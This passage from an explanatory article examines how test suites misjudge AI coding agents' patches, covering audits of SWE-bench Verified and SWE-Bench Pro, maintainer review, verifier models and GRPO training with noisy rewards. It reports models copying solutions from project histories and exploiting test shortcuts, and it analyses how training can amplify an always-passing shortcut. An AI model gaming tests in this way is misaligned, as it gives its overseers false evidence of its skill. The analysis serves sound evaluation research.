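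A patch that behaves differently from the maintainers' patch may still be right. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't say what should happen. For example, a patch for the plotting library Matplotlib let users save a figure to disk and reload it, but the reloaded figure lost its link to the drawing surface, and nobody had stated whether it should keep that link.

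Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of accepted patches were wrong. They extrapolated from the 22 clear cases and added the patches that only the full test suites had caught. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The estimate covers only differences that PatchDiff found using GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model.

These figures also give a rough estimate of $f$. The three agents made a total of 1,500 attempts, and 623 failed the tests. If every failed attempt was incorrect, the tests accepted about 13% of the incorrect work, or about 30% if the undecided patches count as incorrect. The invented value of 0.2 falls between these two estimates.

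A more recent paper, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found more wrong patches by strengthening the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages, which correspond fairly closely to coverage and mutants. Its system first worked out which lines of a program the maintainers' fix could affect and had a language model write tests for those that the existing tests never ran. It then had a model write mutants of the fix that passed the original tests but looked likely to be wrong. Three models voted on whether each mutant behaved differently from the fix. The system added tests to catch wrong mutants that still passed and loosened any test that rejected a harmless one.

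Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place and implies that the original tests had accepted at least 44% of its incorrect patches. That share may be high partly because the new tests are stricter than PatchDiff's comparison. A strong agent's remaining mistakes may also be subtle ones, which would make $f$ higher for better agents. The two studies used different agents and different methods, so we can't separate these explanations by comparing them.

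Some of the 2,184 rejections are also open to dispute. One task asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, and the maintainers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches omitted the conversion. They passed the original test, which used the password "secret", but failed the new test, which used a password that wasn't text. A programmer could reasonably call this a bug, or could argue that nobody had asked for numeric passwords. Yu and colleagues count such patches as incorrect, while Wang and colleagues left two thirds of their sample undecided. The share of wrong patches is therefore probably somewhat less certain than 19.78% suggests.

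### Correct work that fails

The February 2026 audit behind OpenAI's decision to abandon SWE-bench Verified mainly found the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of all audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% the tests checked features that the description never mentioned. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

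One of the strict tests comes from the code checker pylint, which includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program. A user had opened an issue asking for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imported it by that name. The issue never mentions the name, so even an agent that solved the problem failed at the import line unless its solution happened to include a function with the same name.

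A case from SymPy shows how tests can cover more than the task description does. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers that leave a given remainder when raised to a power and divided by another number. It sometimes missed zero as an answer. The maintainers fixed this and two other issues in one pull request, and the tests covered all three. The benchmark's description included only the issue about zero. According to OpenAI, models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

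On tasks like these, $s$ is close to zero for an agent that works from the description alone, so a pass is evidence of something other than skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't require, and the model's written reasoning included the statement that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

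OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. Even this minimum is well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* still reports that estimate but is now labeled "Flawed".

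SWE-Bench Pro, the intended replacement, has longer and harder tasks, but the best models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited it later in 2026, using an automated filter that checked the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Codex-based agents then investigated each flagged task, a researcher made the final decision, and OpenAI classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same set and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%, which led it to withdraw its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that another company, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, after finding that some models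 copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. Some tests were too strict, as in the pylint case. Some descriptions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. Misleading descriptions pointed the agent towards behaviour that the tests rejected. The Decoder describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions called for one space and the hidden test expected two. These three kinds of fault lower $s$. The fourth kind, tests that barely check the requested feature, raises $f$. The engineers named it as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

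An independent audit placed more emphasis on lenient tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined 100 randomly chosen tasks with the help of the model Claude and reported that many tests hardly checked the required behaviour. In one task, users of the forum software NodeBB were supposed to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both relevant tests supplied an email address. Another task, from the program flipt, had an incorrect test. It required the code to return "false" when checking whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4. The project later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark had copied the earlier version, so only incorrect code could pass.

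The way auditors pick tasks may explain part of this difference. Reviewing failed attempts is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it can miss tests that are too lenient, because those let wrong solutions pass. If o3 always passed a task because its test was weak, the audit of SWE-bench Verified would not have included that task among its 138. A random sample avoids this bias, but this one had only 100 tasks, and Claude did much of the reading.

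Tests that are too strict and tests that are too lenient often have the same origin. OpenAI and Yu and colleagues both point out that the maintainers wrote the tests to check one particular change. They had no reason to allow for other correct solutions or to guard against every wrong one. Adding tests to catch more wrong solutions can also lead to more correct ones being rejected, which is why Yu and colleagues had to loosen tests as well as add them.

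Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would include audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. This wouldn't repair the faulty tests, but a buyer could see how much of an agent's score depended on them.

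### Why estimates of wrongly rejected work differ

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found few false negatives in a small check within a study of code review. Project maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that the SWE-bench Verified tests had rejected, and found valid work for only one issue (3.7%). At first, this seems hard to reconcile with the 59.4% in OpenAI's audit.

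The two figures describe different samples. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing over 64 attempts, and this selection is very likely to pick up tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. METR's patches came from a pilot and a follow-up check on three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and METR had not selected them for repeated failure. They weren't a random sample either. Even if they had been, there were only 27 issues, so the true rate could have been as high as 19%.

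The auditors also judged different things. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests or description had a serious flaw, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular rejected patch was good. An agent can easily write a bad patch for a task with an unfair test, and that case would count towards the 59.4% but not towards the 3.7%.

The agent's ability also matters, as the last column of the first table shows. With $s$ and $f$ held fixed, 6% of failed patches are correct when the agent is right half the time, and 36% when it is right 90% of the time. So among the patches that the same tests reject, the share that are correct can be low for older agents and much higher for their successors.

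## What do tests show that code review does not, and what does review catch?

When tests accept bad patches and reject good ones, an obvious alternative is to have somebody read the code. Readers make mistakes too, but often in different places. Suppose an agent fixes the `day_first` bug by rewriting `parse_date` like this:

```python
from datetime import datetime

FORMATS = ["%m/%d/%Y", "%d/%m/%Y"]

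def parse_date(text, day_first=False):
    formats = FORMATS
    if day_first:
        formats.reverse()
    for fmt in formats:
        try:
            return datetime.strptime(text, fmt).date()
        except ValueError:
            pass
    raise ValueError("not a date: " + text)
```

`FORMATS` lists two ways of writing a date, month first and then day first. When the option is on, the function reverses the list. It then tries each format in turn and returns the first date that fits. A busy reviewer could easily approve this, but three calls in a row give a surprising result:

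| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `parse_date("03/04/2026")` | 4 March |
| `parse_date("03/04/2026", day_first=True)` | 3 April |
| `parse_date("03/04/2026")` | 3 April |

The third call is identical to the first but returns a different date. The line `formats = FORMATS` gives the list a second name without copying it, so `reverse()` changes the order for every later call. A fourth call with the option on would reverse the list again and return 4 March, which is the original bug.

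A reader has to work out in their head what Python will do, and can get it wrong by misremembering the language. Running the code removes that step, and a wrong result is a counterexample that anyone can reproduce in a second. A tidy layout or a confident comment might persuade a reader that the function is correct, but it doesn't affect the date the function returns.

Someone still has to think of the right calls to test. `test_day_first` calls the function once, so it passes when run alone. A reviewer who knows that `reverse()` changes a list in place can spot the bug without a test and see that it affects every ambiguous date.

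The function also has a problem that the library's tests might never expose. With the option off, it reads 12/05/2026 as 5 December. The month-first format doesn't fit 13/05/2026, so the function falls back on day-first and returns 13 May. A column of European dates would come out partly wrong, with no error message. Some maintainers would want an error here, and others would accept the guess. The issue doesn't cover this case, so a test has no expected answer to compare with, but a reviewer can raise the question.

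### What do reviewers find?

Studies of human review suggest that much of its value comes from things other than catching bugs. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, interviewed and surveyed developers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of their review comments. The developers said finding defects was their main reason for reviewing, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Reviewing also helped them learn about each other's code and come up with alternative solutions. Beller and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, classified over 1,400 changes to code under review in two projects. About three quarters of the changes made the code easier to maintain, and about a quarter dealt with its functionality.

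Such counts don't show how many bugs the reviewers missed. Measuring that requires code with known bugs. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, started from bugs reported in SWE-bench and searched each project's history for the pull request that had introduced the faulty lines. They then gave that pull request to a model and checked whether any of the model's comments identified the bug.

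Four models reviewed 174 such pull requests, once in a single reading and once by criticising and revising their own reviews. The best two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 with revision, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8.1%, even though 78.0% of its comments were useful in some way, so a team would have little idea from the comments alone how many bugs it missed.

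All of these bugs had got past whoever merged the pull request and whatever tests the project ran at the time, which probably makes them harder to find than average. But Pereira and colleagues used a model to discard bugs that a reviewer couldn't infer from the code, which makes the set easier. With revision, the two GPT-5 models found 46% and 49% of the severe bugs, compared with 27% and 26% of the medium ones.

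Even deciding whether a comment is a hit takes judgment. Scores from three judge models agreed on which reviewers were better, but not on the exact rates. When three expert developers labelled 60 of the comments, agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

Each of these bugs has a fail-to-pass test, but the maintainers wrote it for the fix, when the bug was already in the code. A reviewer might find a bug before anyone knows to test for it.

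Model reviewers also miss many problems on other benchmarks. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) covers reviews with several rounds of comments and revisions. The two review tools tested had consistently low recall (the share of real defects that a reviewer finds). Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 missed many defects because they reported them sparingly. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) instead compares models' reviews with the comments that human engineers wrote on 350 pull requests. Those comments include questions of design and style, but a model gets no credit for finding a bug that the engineers overlooked.

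### Patches that pass the tests and fail the review

METR (2026) applied tests and human review to the same patches. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests from AI agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes. METR didn't tell them who had written it, a precaution that is unnecessary with a test suite. In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected, so the result depends on how the maintainers judged the patches that passed.

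To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by that figure:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of attempts that maintainers accept}}{0.68}.$$

An agent with 34% of its attempts accepted has an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from an agent as one from a person.

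The acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score after the adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. These figures imply that about 58% of the attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. All three came up among patches that had passed the tests. Better tests could in principle catch the first two kinds of problem, like the mistakes PatchDiff found. Tests mostly can't catch the third, since verbose code can still return correct results.

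The reasons patches were rejected varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. Test scores alone would have made Opus 4 look like a clear improvement and would have hidden most of the improvement in Sonnet 4.5.

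The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had merged, which makes it hard to treat review as the true standard. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so the disagreements seem to have been mostly about finishing touches. They were also reviewing patches for old issues, without the projects' usual automated checks. All 47 human patches passed the benchmark's tests, but only because SWE-bench selects tests that the human patches pass.

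The acceptance rate for human work comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. At those extremes, the adjusted gap would remain, at about 16 or 29 points instead of 24. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. The adjusted scores were still roughly half the test scores, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to nitpicking.

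The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had a single maintainer, so some of the difference may be due to one person's strictness.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after the first review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The study covers one agent harness and three Python projects. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models.

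It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Test scores rose about 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend either way.

A smaller METR study from August 2025 did count missing tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis, and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the maintainers' tests, but none of those four included adequate tests of its own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one got the core functionality wrong. Four patches is a very small sample,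 and both projects have unusually high standards. The human versions of the changes also averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

### Verifiers that run code and verifiers that read it

An agent in training makes far more attempts than four maintainers could review, so a model has to do the reviewing. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared models that read an agent's work against verifiers that run its code.

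In the first comparison, an agent made 32 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. A verifier picked one attempt per task, and the benchmark's hidden tests scored the pick. Some verifiers had a model write new tests for the bug and ranked the attempts by the results. Others only read the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's steps, and predicted whether the agent had fixed the issue. SWE-RM is a verifier of the reading kind. It answers YES or NO, and if the logarithms of the two answers' probabilities are $l_y$ and $l_n$, the attempt's score is

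$$r = \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y} + e^{l_n}}.$$

If YES is three times as probable as NO, the score is 0.75.

The table shows how many tasks two agents solved with each verifier's help. The other verifiers come from the earlier projects Agentless, SWE-Gym and DeepSWE.

| Verifier | Method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | runs tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
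| DeepSWE, first verifier | runs tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym | reads | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE, second verifier | reads | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | reads | 62.0% | 74.6% |

Running code can still be better evidence than reading it, even though SWE-RM beats both of the verifiers that run code. Those verifiers relied on tests written by a model, which can be wrong or check the wrong thing. SWE-RM was trained on up to 100,000 trajectories that Shum and colleagues had labelled by running real fail-to-pass tests. A trajectory also normally includes the output of the commands that the agent ran, so a verifier that runs nothing itself can still read those results.

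Verifiers that judge attempts by reading them needed a lot of training. Those trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse as the number of attempts to choose from grew, because a single wrong attempt with a very high score could be chosen over a correct one. With room for 32,000 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), a verifier could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, and it needed four times as much room to score nearly all of them.

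A verifier that is good at picking the best of several attempts can still be a bad source of rewards. Shum and colleagues had two early versions of a verifier that improved an agent's score by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when picking the best of 32 attempts. When they used the two versions as rewards in reinforcement learning, training progressed steadily with one and collapsed with the other. Picking the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, but training uses the scores of all of them. The version used in the failed run was worse at telling correct attempts from incorrect ones across the whole range, and its scores were a poor guide to the chance that an attempt was correct.

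A common measure of that first ability is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect verifier has an AUC of 1. The finished SWE-RM reaches 0.78 and 0.77 on the two agents in the table, so it gives the incorrect attempt the higher score in more than a fifth of such pairs.

For training, Shum and colleagues therefore added its score to the test result:

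$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 + r & \text{if the tests pass,} \\ -0.5 + r & \text{if the attempt is unfinished,} \\ r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Since $r$ lies between 0 and 1, a failing attempt can never get a higher reward than a passing one. The reader's opinion only affects the ranking of attempts with the same test result, such as 20 failed patches, one of which is nearly right.

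An agent trained with this combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. With the reader alone, the agent improved faster at first but did less well later in training. The combined reward also scored highest on four other benchmarks, where tests alone and the reader alone were within 1.3 points of each other. On SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, the agent scored 35.7% with the combined reward, 33.3% with tests alone, 33.0% with the reader alone and 21.0% with the badly calibrated reader.

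*R2E-Gym* (2025) similarly found that its test-writing agents and its reading verifier had complementary strengths in choosing between attempts, and that using both gave significantly larger gains than either alone. The combined system solved 51% of SWE-bench Verified, a record at the time for agents built on open-weight models.

Both papers, though, used a test suite for the final evaluation. The results show that reading helps an agent pass hidden tests, but not that it helps with the verbose code and ignored conventions that METR's maintainers complained about.

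### Putting maintainers' criteria into the score

FrontierCode is an attempt to measure both what tests show and what code review catches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source maintainers write 150 tasks for projects they look after. The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what a patch would need before they would merge it.

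The grader checks these requirements in several ways. Here is how they might apply to the date library:

| Requirement | Method | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The patch does the job | Run hidden tests | `test_day_first` passes |
| Nothing else breaks, and the format is right | Run the project's own commands | The old tests and the formatter finish without errors |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | Run them on the unrepaired code, where they must fail | The agent's new test fails on the old `parse_date` |
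| The patch stays within its task | Limit the files and lines it may change | It changes only `parser.py` and `test_parser.py` |
| The code suits the project | Have a judge model read it against a written criterion | It reuses the library's existing error messages |

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning the maintainer would not merge a patch that fails it, or a less serious point of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

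One task shows what code review can add to a test. In a C++ project called jsonschema, the agent had to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning the program prints. Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and sent the remaining lines straight to the standard error stream. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output would pass. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker.

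To avoid the errors that spoiled earlier benchmarks, the designers also required each task's author to try to pass with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, and then to write a correct solution very different from the expected one to see whether it failed. For some tasks, a model adjusts the tests to match the names the agent chose, which would have helped with the pylint task where the tests imported `get_annotation`. Cognition reports an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's, based on its own analysis.

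Written criteria set the standard once for each task, so every agent is judged by the same one. They don't remove the disagreement between maintainers that METR encountered. Another maintainer of jsonschema might have merged the patch and tidied it up later. The quality criteria also depend on a judge model, which can misread code, as a human can.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger changes and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it in a neighbouring function. While preparing the tasks, Cognition often found overlooked cases in the projects' merged solutions, including one security hole. Its reference solution differs from the merged one in 80% of the tasks.

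| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |

Models that scored within about seven points of each other on the old version are up to 19 points apart on the new one. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November with 49.1%, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%. Both figures come from Anthropic's own comparison, in which Carbon ran at a lower effort setting.

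The share of patches that maintainers would merge is probably somewhat higher than the 49.1% score, because a patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for style. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition also publishes a plain pass rate, and on version 1.1 it gave zero to any run it flagged for looking up the solution online.

### The reviewer's time

Patches that pass all the tests still take up maintainers' time. In the August 2025 study, METR estimated that such patches needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work before anyone could merge them, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original tasks had taken. This saves time for a maintainer who wanted the work done anyway. But an agent can produce patches all day, and getting 20 of them ready to merge would take more than eight hours.

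Model reviewers could take over part of this work, but somebody still has to read their comments. Pereira and colleagues mention that engineers who used such reviewers on live projects lost time to noisy comments. In their measurements, GPT-5-mini found about as many bugs as GPT-5.2, but the share of its comments worth reading was 17 percentage points lower. They recommend using model reviewers to assist people, not to decide what gets merged, because even the best missed about two thirds of the known bugs.

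## What happens when test results are used to train the agent?

The training procedure turns each test result into a number and uses it to change the model, rather than to decide whether to merge a patch. A mistake in the tests can therefore affect every patch the agent writes afterwards.

A common procedure is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train R1. ("Policy" is the technical word for a model that chooses actions.) One round on the date bug would go like this:

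1. The model attempts the task eight times, starting afresh each time. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The tests run on the final code of each attempt. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
3. The procedure calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group.
4. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Whatever the model wrote in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes a little more likely, and whatever it wrote in an attempt with a negative advantage becomes a little less likely. A larger advantage produces a larger change.

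If attempt $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

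| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

A rare result, such as a single pass on a hard task or a single failure on an easy one, therefore changes the model more than a common result does.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the code is right. Suppose one of the two passing patches fixes the bug properly and the other works for slashes but not for hyphens. Both have an advantage of +1.73, so the model becomes more likely to write either. If one of the six failing patches was a correct fix that the tests wrongly rejected, its advantage is also −0.58, like the rest. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

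### When every attempt gets the same result

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every advantage 0. The advantages are also 0 when all eight pass. One failed attempt might have made a nearly correct edit to the right function while another deleted the library, but neither attempt changes the model.

If each attempt passes with probability $m$, independently of the others, the chance of such a group is

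$$m^8 + (1-m)^8.$$

That is under 1% when $m$ is 0.5, 43% when it is 0.1 or 0.9, and 92% when it is 0.01. These groups take a lot of compute, because a coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one attempt. This is another reason to train on tasks that the model solves only some of the time, as CodeMidas does.

Weak tests can reward incorrect work on a task that the agent can't solve at all. If all eight attempts failed, the model would stay unchanged. But if incorrect work has a 20% chance of passing, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the eight attempts passes. If exactly one does, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

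Rewarding the share of tests that an attempt passes could help with uninformative groups, but it can also give a high reward to an attempt that changes nothing. A typical SWE-bench task has about 51 pass-to-pass tests and often only one fail-to-pass test, so such an attempt would score about 98%.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRPO*, give partial credit but make hard tests count for more. If a share $\rho_j$ of the model's current attempts pass test $j$, the test starts with the weight

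$$w_j = e^{-\alpha\rho_j},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much difficulty matters. With $\alpha = 3$, for example, a test that 90% of attempts pass has a weight of 0.07, and one that 10% pass has a weight of 0.74. A second step reduces the weight of tests whose pass rates are close together, so that a crowd of easy tests can't outweigh a hard one. The method combines this partial credit with the usual all-or-nothing result. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which inflates advantages on tasks that are very easy or very hard.

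VeRPO increased the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved at the first attempt by up to 8.83% over the other methods tested, with almost no extra computation. The training problems were self-contained puzzles, with suites of tests that the method could weigh against each other. A repository task with one fail-to-pass test gives it much less to compare.

Another approach compares the attempts with one another. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model being trained to judge pairs of its own failed attempts and pick the one that made more progress, for instance by searching the right part of the code or making a plausible edit. The model has access to the maintainers' fix while judging, but not while attempting the task. The procedure converts these choices into a score between −0.15 and +0.15 and adds it to the test reward, so a failed attempt always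 scores well below a pass.

With this addition, Qwen3-14B solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% after training on tests alone. The larger Qwen3-32B went from 34.4% to 35.5%, which could be chance, because scores varied by about that much between evaluation runs. In a shorter training run of the 14B model, Wu and colleagues also tried adding random scores in the same range. The model solved 30.9% with random scores, 31.0% with tests alone and 33.2% with the real comparisons, so how the failed attempts are ranked seems to matter, not merely that their scores differ.

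The limit of 0.15 protects less than it might appear to if GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, as it usually does. In a group of eight failed attempts, one might score +0.15, one −0.15 and the other six 0. The standard deviation is only 0.075, so the two nonzero scores become advantages of +2 and −2. A mistaken comparison could then change the model about as much as a false positive.

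### How errors in the tests affect learning

Let $q$ be the share of attempts that are really correct. With $s$ and $f$ again standing for the chances that correct and incorrect work pass, the correct and incorrect passes add up to

$$\text{observed pass rate} = qs + (1-q)f = f + (s-f)q.$$

Suppose the tests pass 95% of correct solutions ($s = 0.95$) and 20% of incorrect ones ($f = 0.2$). If an agent improves from 40% to 50% correct, its pass rate rises from 50% to 57.5%, which is 7.5 points for a true gain of 10.

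The pass rate can also rise by 7.5 points without the agent getting better. If the agent stays at 40% correct but $f$ rises from 0.2 to 0.325, because more of its wrong patches pass the tests, the pass rate again goes from 50% to 57.5%. The two cases can't be told apart from the pass rate alone.

The difference $s - f$ also affects how strongly training favours correct work. The average reward is $s$ for correct attempts and $f$ for incorrect ones, so in a large group their average advantages differ by $(s-f)/\sigma$. When half the attempts are correct, this gap is 2 with perfect tests and about 1.5 with the imperfect ones. When only a tenth are correct, it is 3.3 with perfect tests and 1.7 with the imperfect ones. About 65% of the attempts that pass the imperfect tests are then wrong, but training still favours correct work on average because a correct attempt is more likely to pass than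 an incorrect one.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how this affects a long training run. If $s$ is greater than $f$, the share of correct attempts keeps rising towards 100%, and errors in the tests only slow the rise. If the two are equal, training pushes the share neither up nor down. If $s$ is less than $f$, the model gets steadily worse. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with some of the rewards deliberately falsified, and accuracy on separate problems switched between rising and falling at about the predicted point.

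A real training run has a fixed budget, so slower learning usually means a worse model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model in that experiment reached 20.8% with accurate rewards. With $s - f$ at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

In rare cases, $s$ is less than $f$. For example, the flipt task in SWE-Bench Pro had a test that only incorrect code could pass, so an agent trained on it would learn to write incorrect code.

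Rad and colleagues' result assumes that checking errors fall at random among the wrong attempts. But a test suite's errors aren't random, because it misses the same mistake every time. Suppose that a fifth of the wrong attempts use a shortcut that always passes, and the rest never pass. The average $f$ is 0.2, well below an $s$ of 0.95. But because the shortcut always passes, it earns a higher average reward than correct work. Training therefore makes the shortcut more common, which raises $f$, and the pass rate improves throughout.

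The studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey broadly fit this account. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, and 76% when none were. This tolerance depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, the checker wrongly accepted arithmetic responses that contained the word "python". The model trained with that checker got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct one. When the same kind of trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

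Training with a weak test suite doesn't always teach a model to exploit it. A study of short Python problems found that lenient tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. The wrong programs that passed didn't become more common over 800 training steps, presumably because they shared no simple trick. But Gupta and Joshi found little evidence on agents that work in repositories. Most of the studies they found concern mathematics, and 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

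### Removing tasks whose tests don't match

Some of these errors can be dealt with before training starts. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper from the Qwen Team, describes a judge that inspects training tasks made from GitHub pull requests. The judge is an agent that explores the task's container, runs commands and reads the tests. It then decides whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests check what the instruction asks for. It does this several times and takes a majority vote.

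The Qwen Team compared the judge with human labels using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the judge raises false alarms or misses cases. The version that also saw the maintainers' fix scored 91 on clarity and 81 on whether the tests matched. The second question is harder because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

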